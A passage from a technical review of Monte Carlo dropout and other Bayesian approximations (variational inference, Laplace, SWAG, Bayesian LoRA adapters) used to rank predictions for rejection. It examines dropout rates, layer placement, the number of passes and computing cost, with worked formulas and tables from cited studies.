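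The published figures are not fully consistent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. An average confidence of 0.95 allows an average entropy of at most 0.21 nats, but the reported values for right and wrong predictions imply an average of about 0.54. The study also reports that after temperature scaling and with a new threshold of 0.54, keeping the most confident half gave an accuracy more than 11 points above the baseline. With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the recordings. At the fitted temperature, the new threshold equals about 0.80 on the original scale, so it changes the answers only for recordings between 0.7 and 0.8, few of which should be in the most confident half. Both tests therefore keep nearly the same recordings with nearly the same answers, so accuracy cannot be 60% in one and more than 11 points above the baseline in the other. Ranking the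 recordings again and comparing their single-pass and dropout probabilities would show which figure is right.

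## Tests of other Bayesian approximations

All of the cough detector's dropout passes made the same mistake, and a different way of sampling weights might have exposed it. Three common alternatives replace dropout's on-or-off switches with Gaussian distributions over the weights. They differ in how they set the Gaussians' widths and in how much extra computation they need.

### A mean and a variance for each weight

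Mean-field variational inference draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training minimises the same kind of variational objective as in Gal and Ghahramani's argument, but adjusts each σ as well as each μ. At test time, every stochastic pass draws a new set of weights, so all the scores built from dropout passes can be computed in the same way.

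For a single linear layer with activations aᵢ, the spread is

variance of the output = Σσᵢ²aᵢ²

In the dropout formula, the multiplier of aᵢ² depends on the size of the weight and the dropout rate. Here, training can set the multiplier separately for each weight, so a large weight that the data determine closely can have a small variance. Suppose three weights have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 1. An input with activations of 2, 1 and 0 has an output variance of 0.05, but an input with activations of 2, 1 and 1 has an output variance of 1.05, because the poorly determined third weight now contributes to the output.

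Other approximations can share some of dropout's limits. If a network has one hidden layer and only its output weights are random, the variance is a sum of squared activations with positive multipliers, as with dropout. By the convexity argument of Foong and colleagues, the network therefore cannot show extra uncertainty between two clusters of data.

Mean-field inference stores two numbers per weight and needs its own training run, plus one forward pass per sample of the weights at test time. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call the memory and computing overhead substantial, and cut the memory up to eightfold by storing the numbers in 4 bits. They test whether expected entropy identifies ambiguous digits and whether mutual information identifies photographs of clothing, but they do not measure error detection. The best evidence on errors comes from the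 retinopathy benchmark of Band and colleagues, where a mean-field network was the only one that gained from referral on the Indian images.

In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that existing Bayesian networks do worse than non-Bayesian methods, possibly because nobody knows what a sensible prior over individual weights looks like. Their method uses a prior over functions instead. They approximate the network by a linear function of its weights near the mean, which makes its outputs Gaussian, so their KL divergence from the prior has a formula. At each training step, they draw sets of "context points" from a distribution the user chooses, and penalise the largest divergence found on any set. With a wide prior, this keeps predictions uncertain at context points far from the training data.

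This approach addresses the flat dropout intervals that Djupskås and colleagues observed. Rudner and colleagues report better accuracy, robustness to shift and detection of shifted inputs than other methods. Those gains may not carry over to errors on familiar inputs, because the context points do not train the network to be less certain about a typical image that it misclassifies.

### A Gaussian fitted to the curvature

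The Laplace approximation takes a trained network and centres a Gaussian on its weights. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training objective at those weights. If the objective rises steeply when a weight moves, the data determine that weight closely, so its standard deviation is small. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of 4 gives 0.5.

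A full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so many users apply the method to the last layer only. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each input into a list of features φ. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, point out that this needs no retraining. With two classes it does not need repeated passes either. If the ordinary logit is m and its variance under the Gaussian is s² = φᵀΣφ, where Σ is the covariance of the last-layer weights, the averaged probability is approximately the one given by a smaller logit:

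corrected logit = m / √(1 + πs²/8)

The ordinary logit can grow without limit far from the training data, but s grows along with it, so the corrected logit levels off. For example, if the logit is always twice its standard deviation, the corrected confidence can never exceed 0.96. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that such a limit exists even when only the last layer has a distribution over its weights.

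### When the correction changes the order

Dividing by a positive number cannot change the sign of the logit, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Any change in AURC must therefore come from how the inputs are ranked by confidence.

If s is the same for every input, the correction divides all logits by one constant. With two classes this softens the probabilities and leaves the order alone, as temperature scaling does. The order also stays the same if s is proportional to m, because the corrected logit still rises with m. An input with the larger logit m₁ drops below one with logit m₂ only if

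(1 + πs₁²/8) / (1 + πs₂²/8) > (m₁/m₂)²

The table applies the correction to three inputs.

| Input | Logit | Standard deviation of logit | Softmax response | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.927 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.871 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 | 0.953 | 0.834 |

A's logit is twice as noisy as B's, but A still ranks above B. C drops to last because its logit is five times as noisy as B's. An input with a logit of 3 falls below B only if its standard deviation is at least 1.94.

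Whether such differences arise depends on the features. In a two-class network, each training example adds curvature in the direction of its own features, with a weight of p(1 − p). That weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore has very little curvature, and the prior largely determines the covariance, so s² is roughly the prior variance times the squared length of the feature vector. The correction can still reorder inputs, but by the length of their feature vectors, whether or not the training data covered those features.

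The user can also change the prior variance after training. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls as the prior variance rises and returns to the uncorrected value as it approaches zero, so a small prior variance leaves the ranking of inputs by softmax confidence almost unchanged. If the earlier layers give a spoken letter and a cough the same features, both get the same predictive variance, and no last-layer method can distinguish them.

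The proofs cover two classes. With more classes, even a constant divisor can reorder some inputs, as with temperature scaling.

### Weights visited late in training

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG, which estimates the Gaussian from the path the weights take during training. After ordinary training, the optimiser continues at a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, and SWAG records them at intervals. The Gaussian's mean is the average of these snapshots. Its covariance combines each weight's variance across the snapshots with a term, estimated from the last few snapshots, that captures how the weights vary together.

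If one weight takes the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and another takes 0.2, 1.8, 0.6 and 1.4, both average 1.0, but the second has 80 times the variance. SWAG therefore varies the second weight much more from pass to pass.

SWAG requires some further training, storage for the snapshots, and one pass per draw. In one comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), it stored 208 million numbers, compared with 1.5 million for a compact variational network. Keeping only the average of the snapshots and running a single pass takes less computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) treats this average as the baseline that SWAG must beat to justify the extra computation for the covariance.

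Maddox and colleagues report that SWAG does well compared with MC dropout and other methods at calibration, transfer learning and detecting unfamiliar inputs. There is less evidence on error detection. Mucsányi and colleagues included Laplace and SWAG in the ImageNet benchmark where most methods had nearly the same error-detection AUROC as a single pass.

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested all three approximations in networks that label each four-second window of a mouse's electrical recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained the networks on 169 day-long recordings and tested them on familiar mice and on five shifted datasets, which included mice with narcolepsy, recordings from other laboratories, and rats.

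Averaging over sampled weights often improved selective prediction compared with using a single set of weights. It also generally improved accuracy under shift, so some of the benefit probably comes from better predictions. The best methods averaged several separately trained networks, and they outperformed those that sample weights around one trained solution. Djupskås and colleagues had found the same with dropout on regression problems. Sørensen and colleagues did not include MC dropout among the nine methods they compared.

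### Mutual information split by class

Mutual information does not show which classes the passes disagree about. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide it among the classes. If class k has mean probability μₖ over the passes and variance vₖ, its share is

Cₖ = vₖ / (2μₖ)

The formula comes from approximating the entropy by a quadratic around the average prediction, and the shares add up to roughly the mutual information. With two classes, their sum is the approximation that Jain and Bates trace to MacKay.

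Dividing by the mean matters for rare classes. A class with a mean probability of 0.06 can have a variance of at most 0.056, while a class at 0.5 can reach 0.25. A score based on raw variance therefore tends to give little weight to disagreement between passes about the rare class. Cₖ can reach 0.47 for the rare class and 0.25 for the other.

Toure and Stephens tested the idea on 39,970 retinal photographs from three public collections, graded from 0 (healthy) to 3 (severe). Grades 2 and 3 need treatment. They built a variational version of EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, that stores most of its large weight matrices as products of two thin matrices and learns Gaussians over their entries. With 30 passes per image, it was 79.4% accurate on 7,948 test images.

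Their main score is the larger of C₂ and C₃. They measure risk as the share of accepted grade 2 and 3 images that the network labels 0 or 1, which we call the missed-disease rate. This rate, averaged over all coverages, was 0.285 for their score and 0.436 for mutual information, a reduction of 34.7%. The table also gives results for a separate network with MC dropout and for CBEC, a second score that Toure and Stephens propose. CBEC is high when a healthy grade and a diseased grade both have large shares and their probabilities move in opposite directions from pass to pass.

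| Score | Variational: missed-disease rate | Variational: accuracy at 80% coverage | Dropout: missed-disease rate | Dropout: accuracy at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of C₂ and C₃ | 0.285 | 82.7% | 0.419 | 85.4% |
| CBEC | 0.416 | 84.0% | 0.197 | 86.7% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 83.8% | 0.425 | 86.4% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 84.2% | 0.249 | 87.1% |
| Averaged softmax score | 0.639 | 84.6% | 0.268 | 87.4% |

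The baselines also included three variance-based scores and a version of mutual information computed for one class at a time. They did not include softmax response from a deterministic pass, so the study does not show whether 30 passes were worth running.

When selective risk is measured as the error rate on all accepted inputs, the averaged softmax score was better than the class-specific score, with an area under the curve of 0.126 against 0.143. The 34.7% reduction does not apply to this measure. The averaged softmax score also had the highest accuracy at 80% coverage with both networks, as expected from Chow's rule.

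The missed-disease rate counts only the diseased images that the system accepts, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean fewer missed patients either. At 80% coverage of the variational network's predictions, the class-specific score accepts 1,293 diseased images and the network misses 30.2% of them, or about 390. Mutual information accepts 1,183 and the network misses 33.9%, or about 401. The difference is 11 patients, or about 3%. The rate can be even more misleading at very low coverage. If a system accepts 800 images that it confidently calls healthy and two of them are diseased, its missed-disease rate is 100%.

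### Posterior quality against choice of score

Toure and Stephens conclude that the posterior approximation affects uncertainty at least as much as the choice of score. Of the ten scores they tested, their main one ranked first with the variational network but fifth with MC dropout, about level with mutual information. They attribute the drop to MC dropout's very lopsided distributions for rare grades, where the quadratic approximation becomes unreliable. By their diagnostic, the quadratic approximation was reliable for 63% of grade 3 images with the variational network but only 22% with dropout.

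A third experiment complicates that explanation. With an ensemble of five networks, the approximation was reliable for 85% of grade 3 images, yet the main score did worse than mutual information, with a rate of 0.390 against 0.354. CBEC had the lowest rate of the scores compared, at 0.223. The 34.7% advantage is therefore specific to one network, and a reliable approximation for a high share of images is not enough to reproduce it.

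The results also do not show that a better approximation of the posterior makes it easier to reject errors. Toure and Stephens regard dropout as the cruder approximation, but the dropout network was more accurate at 80% coverage with every score they tried on both networks. The networks differ in training as well as in how they sample weights, so the higher accuracy could come from better predictions rather than better rejection. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test images, so they do not include variation between training runs.

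Toure and Stephens also question methods that add a distribution only after the features are fixed. They randomised 10% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and compared how fast mutual information and expected entropy grew. When the whole network was variational, mutual information grew by at most 0.04% for each 1% increase in expected entropy. With a frozen pretrained network and a variational final part, it grew by 0.74% to 1.83%. This result raises doubts about last-layer Laplace, although they did not test Laplace or SWAG. The problem matters less for rejection, which does not need a clean separation of the two kinds of uncertainty.

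Mutual information was better than the averaged softmax score at detecting unfamiliar inputs in a test by Toure and Stephens. They trained small variational networks to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients, then tested whether the scores could identify newborns. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.688 for the averaged softmax score. Someone choosing a rejection score from this test would have picked mutual information, even though it accepted more errors than the averaged softmax score in the retinopathy experiment.

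### Bayesian adapters for language models

A distribution over every weight of a large language model would take too much memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) offers a smaller target. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Bayesian versions put a distribution over those numbers:

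- Laplace-LoRA, from *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), fits a Gaussian to the curvature around a trained adapter, in all the layers that have one.
- *BLoB* (2024) learns a mean and a variance for each entry of one of the two thin matrices during fine-tuning.
- *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), or TFB, takes a trained adapter and searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves its performance on a reference dataset almost unchanged.
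- ScalaBL, a variational method from 2025, learns only one variance per rank, so eight in this example.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on several sizes of the Qwen3 model. The table shows results for the smallest size (0.6 billion parameters) on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score is the squared error of the class probabilities. Lower is better for both.

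| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.1% | 0.363 | 0.749 |
| Ordinary adapter, temperature scaling | 60.1% | 0.084 | 0.544 |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 60.8% | 0.348 | 0.724 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 62.3% | 0.245 | 0.607 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 58.3% | 0.057 | 0.536 |
| TFB | 60.4% | 0.224 | 0.609 |
| ScalaBL | 62.8% | 0.122 | 0.514 |
| BLoB | 63.3% | 0.045 | 0.479 |

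Samplawski and colleagues report accuracy, calibration error, likelihood and the Brier score, none of which measures error detection. They note that nearly all work on Bayesian adapters follows the evaluation used for Laplace-LoRA, which centres on the first three. The Brier score depends partly on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. But temperature scaling barely changes that ranking, and it still achieves about three quarters of BLoB's improvement in Brier score over the ordinary adapter. The rest of BLoB's lead could come from higher accuracy, better ranking, or both.

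The Bayesian adapters' advantage also depends on having little data. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they scored better on uncertainty metrics than ordinary adapters when the training set was small, but the results of all methods converged as it grew. The variational adapters need ten passes per question. Laplace-LoRA does not sample weights, but it was slower than an ordinary adapter and used far more memory than any other method.

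In an experiment closer to a test of rejection, Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images and measured the average predictive entropy on the questions the model got wrong. Laplace-LoRA and the variational adapters had much higher entropy on these errors than the ordinary adapter, though temperature scaling was again competitive. However, this test does not measure error detection, because a method that raised entropy equally on right and wrong answers would also do well.

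## Experiments that vary the dropout rate, the layers and the number of passes

The dropout experiments described so far used rates from 0.01 to 0.5, dropout in one layer or all layers, and 5 to 100 passes. Some of the differences between their results may come from these settings, which the user has to choose.

### What a new rate does to the ranking

Suppose dropout acts only on the units that feed a linear output layer, and the weights stay fixed. By the linear-layer formula, the variance of each logit is p/(1 − p) times a sum that depends on the input but not on the dropout rate p. Changing the rate therefore multiplies every logit variance by the same factor. A score based on logit variance ranks inputs in the same order at every rate, so it rejects the same ones.

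The softmax function can break this rule. In a two-class problem, suppose a single unit contributes 3 to the logit of input A, and four units contribute 0.5 each to the logit of input B. A's logit has nine times the variance of B's at any rate, but the averaged softmax score changes its order:

| Dropout rate | Averaged probability, A | Averaged probability, B | Rejected first |
|---|---|---|---|
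| 0 | 0.953 | 0.881 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.919 | 0.876 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.749 | 0.844 | A |

At a rate of 0.5, half the passes drop the only unit that supports the prediction on A, and those passes each give a probability of 0.5. The new order is better only if predictions that depend on a single unit are wrong more often than others.

With dropout in several layers, changing the dropout rate p can even change which inputs have the larger logit variance. In a linear network with two dropout layers, the second layer also multiplies the noise from the first, so the variance has one part proportional to r = p/(1 − p) and another proportional to r². One input might have a variance of 2r + r² and another 4r². At a rate of 0.1 these variances are 0.23 and 0.05, and at 0.5 they are 3 and 4. Retraining at the new rate also changes the weights, so there is then no theoretical guarantee about the order.

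### Experiments that change the rate

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, checked the linear case by training a layer of 500 units to output the mean of 3,200 numbers centred on 10. They measured an output variance of 0.058 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.214 at a rate of 0.5, close to the 0.050 and 0.199 that their formula predicts. When they made the numbers ten times as spread out, the measured variances rose only to 0.076 and 0.249, an increase they attribute to sampling noise.

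Verdoja and Kyrki also trained a nonlinear network on noisy points whose mean was 0.5 everywhere. When the last layer had a bias, a constant that dropout never removes, training drove the network's weights to zero and the bias alone produced the prediction. The dropout variance then disappeared, although the data were still noisy. Without the bias, the variance was the same for all inputs and rose with the dropout rate. These were all regression experiments, and none tested error detection.

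In particle physics, *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline* (2025) tests one network, trained at a dropout rate of 0.1 and run at rates from 0.05 to 0.95. For outputs with the same mean score, the spread stayed at the same order of magnitude at all rates below 0.3, and the paper concludes that the choice of rate does not matter. But the linear-layer formula predicts that the standard deviation nearly triples between 0.05 and 0.3, which is still within an order of magnitude. If it does, a rejection threshold chosen at one rate could accept far fewer inputs at another. The test also did not measure how well the spread ranks errors.

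Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, used three search algorithms to choose the rates of two dropout layers and the widths of two hidden layers. Because the widths also varied and the training loss included a penalty on predictive entropy, the results do not isolate the effect of the dropout rate. The researchers measured accuracy, calibration and "uncertainty accuracy", which is the share of predictions that are either right with entropy below a threshold or wrong with entropy above it.

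On heart scans, with features from a ResNet-50, the best search raised uncertainty accuracy from 94.3% to 98.5%. A system that called every prediction certain would have an uncertainty accuracy equal to its ordinary accuracy, which was 97.1% before the search and 98.3% after it. The original dropout flags were therefore worse than no flags, and the tuned ones were only about 0.3 points better. Two of the three searches gave dropout rates near 0.25 and 0.5 for the two layers and the third gave 0.15 and 0.12, but their uncertainty accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other.

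In *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties*, Barton, Sahlén and colleagues (2026) sorted the spectra of stars and galaxies into 13 classes and found that accuracy was highest at dropout rates between 8% and 18%. At 12.5%, averaging 100 passes gave an accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 91.5% for a network trained without dropout. Calibration error was 1.8% for both. They did not measure error detection in their search over rates, and the rate that gives the most accurate averages may not be the best for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

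Calibration can also depend on the dropout rate. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) predicted the genetic type and grade of brain tumours from MRI scans, and moderate rates gave the most reliable probabilities. Their uncertainty scores helped to detect errors, but splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts did not consistently improve on predictive uncertainty alone.

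*Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, by Holm, Wright and Augenstein, has the most direct test of how the dropout rate affects rejection. They classified news articles into 20 topics, applying dropout only before the final linear layer, and rejected the articles with the least certain predictions. The table gives macro F1, in percent, on the remaining articles.

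| Score | None rejected | 10% rejected | 30% rejected | 40% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 passes, rate 0.1 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.8 |
| Average of 50 passes, rate 0.3 | 86.0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Average of 50 passes, rate 0.5 | 85.9 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Softmax response | 85.8 | 90.7 | 96.2 | 97.4 |

Changing the dropout rate made almost no difference, as we would expect with a single dropout layer before a linear output. Softmax response was well ahead at rejection rates of 30% or more. This gap is surprising because averaging at a dropout rate of 0.1 should barely change the softmax ranking, so it may come from some other difference in how the two scores were computed. A score based on how many passes voted for each class came much closer to softmax response, reaching 97.0 with 40% rejected.

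### Dropout in the last layer or throughout

*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, describes last-layer dropout as common practice. Last-layer dropout needs little computation but, like last-layer Laplace, cannot distinguish inputs that the earlier layers map to the same features. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) describes two intermediate options, placing one dropout layer directly after the feature extractor or using dropout throughout the layers that follow the extractor.

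Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, used AURC to compare training only the last layer with dropout against training the whole network with it. They first trained a deep network in the ordinary way. For the last-layer version, they ran every training example through this network, stored the inputs to the last layer, and trained only that layer with dropout. For the full version, they started from the same weights and trained the whole network with dropout. They made the same comparison for three other ways of sampling weights.

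Brosse and colleagues concluded that there is "limited value" in adding uncertainty to more than the last layer. On ImageNet, the last-layer methods they tested strongly outperformed a single trained network, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's last-layer dropout score was far worse than softmax response. The results may differ because Geifman and El-Yaniv used only the variance, while Brosse and colleagues also tested the averaged softmax score and the entropy of the classes predicted across passes. Their conclusion is also weaker evidence about dropout alone, because it covers four methods together.

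Last-layer dropout can also produce too little spread to rank inputs. Saran and colleagues ran the same trained genomics networks with different dropout settings. On the simulated DNA task, with dropout active in one layer, the median standard deviation was only 0.00002. It was exactly zero for 10% of the test inputs, so no threshold can separate those inputs from one another. Turning on dropout in every layer increased the spread 10 to 100 times. At a rate of 0.5 in all layers, it reached 0.16, and the network was uncertain about every sequence. The accuracy of the averaged prediction did not change with the settings, so measuring accuracy would not have revealed these differences.

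In transformers, dropout can also be applied in the attention layers or in the feed-forward layers between them. Caiado and Hahsler varied the placement in their accuracy experiments and point out that most earlier work did not separate the two.

Randomness in the earlier layers may help more on harder tasks. Klein, Selker and colleagues (2025) trained variational networks with Gaussian weights either in all layers or only in the last one, and tested how well they separated familiar images from images of house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC was 0.892 for all layers and 0.890 for the last layer only. With CINIC-10, a harder set of small photographs, it was 0.862 for all layers and 0.810 for the last layer only. These networks did not use dropout, and detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from detecting errors, but the result is a reason to avoid using an easy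 dataset to decide which layers should be random.

### How many passes the scores need

The standard error of an average over T independent passes is the standard deviation across passes divided by √T, so halving it takes four times as many passes. If the probability of the predicted class has a standard deviation of 0.1 across passes, the standard error is 0.032 with 10 passes and 0.014 with 50.

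This noise can put inputs in the wrong order. Suppose two inputs would have averages of 0.80 and 0.77 after unlimited passes, and each has a spread of 0.1. The third column of the table gives the chance that a finite number of passes reverses their order. The fourth gives the typical error in an estimated variance, which is about √(2/(T − 1)) times the true variance when the outputs follow a bell curve.

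| Passes | Standard error of the average | Chance of the wrong order | Typical error in the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 25% | 47% |
| 30 | 0.018 | 12% | 26% |
| 50 | 0.014 | 7% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2% | 14% |

Ten passes put the two inputs in the wrong order a quarter of the time, but this does little harm because the inputs have nearly the same chance of error. Inputs that differ more in risk are rarely put in the wrong order. The variance is much harder to estimate than the average, which may be why Xin and colleagues needed at least 20 passes for the variance to match softmax response.

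Entropy computed from the average of a finite number of passes is also too low in expectation, because entropy curves downwards and random errors in the average reduce it more than they raise it. Suppose each pass gives one of two classes a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The true average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, but a single pass always has an entropy of 0.325. With two passes, the average is 0.5 half the time and 0.9 or 0.1 the other half, so the expected entropy is (0.693 + 0.325)/2 = 0.509.

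The shortfall is approximately the mutual information divided by T. In the example, the mutual information is 0.368 nats, and two passes underestimate the predictive entropy by 0.184 nats. Expected entropy has no such bias, because it averages the entropies of the single passes. The estimated mutual information is therefore too low by the same amount, or about 10% with 10 passes and 2% with 50. Predictive entropy is underestimated most on the inputs where the passes disagree most, so those inputs look safer than they should. The same pattern appeared in the networks of Klein and colleagues, where expected entropy was stable as the number of samples grew, while predictive entropy and mutual information needed more samples, especially on unfamiliar images.

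Before their main experiments on text, Gu and Hopkins tested 10, 30 and 50 passes on three of their tasks (film reviews, paraphrases and a small inference task), training five networks for each setting. Results were slightly better with 30 passes than with 10 and differed little between 30 and 50, so they chose 30. Bernhardt and colleagues similarly saw no notable improvement beyond ten passes in their medical experiments.

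The benefit of adding passes also levels off in tests that use other measures. In Barton and colleagues' simulated survey, 50, 100 and 200 passes all gave an accuracy of about 93.9%. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of two-class models, used 200 passes and found no significant change with 50 or 500. In Holm and colleagues' news experiment, macro F1 rose from 82.1% with one pass to 86.2% with ten, then stayed between 85.4% and 85.9% with 25 to 1,000.

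Running many passes does not guarantee a better rejection score. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, ran 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by variance. The selective risk was 2.92% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for softmax response, and 1.08% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05%. For scores that do need many passes, *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes reducing the computation by combining many estimates that each use few passes with a small number that use many.

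### Computation and delay

Fifty full passes need about 50 times the computation of one, but a processor with spare capacity can run 50 copies of an input as one batch in little more than the time of a single pass. A busy server has no spare capacity, so the extra passes delay other requests or require more machines. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes that repeated passes slow down large models in particular.

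Placement can reduce the computation itself. Everything before the first active dropout layer gives the same result in every pass, so the network needs to compute it only once. If a fraction f of the computation comes after that point, T passes cost

(1 − f) + Tf

ordinary passes. With f at 1% and 50 passes, this is 0.99 + 0.50, or about 1.5 ordinary passes, compared with 50 if the network repeats everything. The saving shrinks quickly as dropout moves towards the input. With f at 10% the cost is 5.9 passes, and with f at 50% it is 25.5.

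Ma and Kaewell (2020), in *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, used Monte Carlo dropout to identify radio transmitters. They turned on only the dropout layers near the output and reused the computation from earlier layers in each pass. They report that the system could recognise when a transmitter was missing from its training data, which is a different task from detecting errors.

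Holm and colleagues also reused the earlier features, but their measured times were far from the ideal. The table gives the time for the forward passes over each whole test set.

| Test set | One ordinary pass | 50 dropout passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.004 s | 1.01 s | 272 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.013 s | 1.09 s | 84 |
| Wikipedia (citation needed) | 0.015 s | 1.11 s | 75 |
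| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.039 s | 1.39 s | 36 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.407 s | 4.91 s | 12 |

Holm and colleagues say that Monte Carlo dropout takes about ten times as long as ordinary prediction, but this fits only the largest test set. On the other four, the ordinary times vary by a factor of ten, while the dropout times are all between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds. Most of the dropout time therefore looks like a fixed overhead of about 0.02 seconds per pass, which better code might reduce. Combining the passes by counting votes took another 12 seconds on 20 Newsgroups and 216 seconds on IMDb, while averaging the probabilities took less than 0.002 seconds.

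Monte Carlo dropout may be practical even when it is much slower than an ordinary network. On simulated spectra, Barton and colleagues' network took 1.17 milliseconds per spectrum for 100 passes, compared with 0.015 milliseconds for an ordinary network. The survey they were preparing for expects up to 40 million spectra in five years. At these speeds, one graphics processor would classify them all in about 13 hours with dropout and 10 minutes without it. The same slowdown could make the method impractical for a service that answers millions of requests a day.

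### Replacing the passes with a single one

Some methods avoid sampling by calculating the mean and variance of every unit's output, layer by layer, in one pass. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) describes this as a compromise between running many passes and using only the mean weights. The calculation usually ignores correlations between units. In a transformer, tracking them would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much memory.

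Klein and colleagues tested such a method, the Probabilistic Forward Pass, as a replacement for sampling from a network with Gaussian weights. For one weight w and one activation x, both random and independent, the variance of the product is

σw²μx² + μw²σx² + σw²σx²

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. If the weight has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the product has a mean of 6 and a variance of 2.25 + 4 + 0.25 = 6.5. A linear layer adds up these means and variances. A ReLU then turns part of each distribution into zeros, and the method replaces the result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, but the Gaussian no longer shows that half the values are exactly zero.

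They measured speed on a small ARM processor of the kind used in embedded devices. The sampled network ran 30 passes.

| Network and batch size | Ordinary network | 30 sampled passes | Probabilistic Forward Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, 1 image | 0.094 ms | 598 ms | 0.152 ms |
| ResNet-18, 1 image | 0.035 s | 29.1 s | 0.763 s |
| ResNet-18, 100 images | 3.5 s | 155 s | 69 s |

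The single pass was 3,936 times as fast as sampling in the first row, 38 times as fast in the second and 2.2 times as fast in the third. Most of the 3,936-fold gain must come from the software, because thirty runs of the ordinary small network would take about 3 milliseconds, not the 598 that sampling took. Klein and colleagues compiled and tuned their own method for the processor, but ran the sampled network in a general-purpose library for probabilistic models.

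For someone using MC dropout, the ordinary network is the better baseline for judging the Probabilistic Forward Pass's speed, because a dropout pass takes about as long as an ordinary one. On ResNet-18, the Probabilistic Forward Pass took about as long as 20 ordinary passes. It would therefore take only about a third less time than 30 equally well-compiled dropout passes, and more time than ten of them.

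The approximation also performed worse on harder data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.959, compared with 0.892 for the sampled network. With CINIC-10, its AUROC was 0.783, compared with 0.862 for the sampled network, and accuracy fell from 81.5% to 63.9%. Klein and colleagues did not measure error detection, but a classifier that loses 18 points of accuracy would have a much higher selective risk at full coverage, however well its scores ranked the predictions.

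### Choosing the settings on held-out data

Someone with a trained network can choose most of these settings without retraining. The first step is to set aside labelled examples that resemble the inputs the classifier will receive, and divide them into a tuning set and a final test set. Softmax response, computed in 64-bit precision, gives the baseline risk-coverage curve.

The training dropout rate, with every dropout layer on, is a sensible starting point because the Bayesian argument applies to that setting. If the user runs 100 passes on the tuning set and saves all the class probabilities, they can compare every score and every smaller number of passes from the same file. Drawing several random subsets of 10, 20 or 50 passes shows how much the selective risk varies by chance. The user needs only as many passes as it takes for the risk to stop improving.

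Next, the user can repeat the run with only the last dropout layer on. If the risk at the required coverage is about the same, this version is the better choice because it takes less compute. Other rates are worth testing mainly when several layers use dropout, or when many inputs have a spread of zero. For each setting, the user can separate better ordering from better accuracy by ranking the predictions of the ordinary pass first and then the averaged predictions. Changing the dropout rate or placement changes the scale of the scores, so it requires a new threshold.

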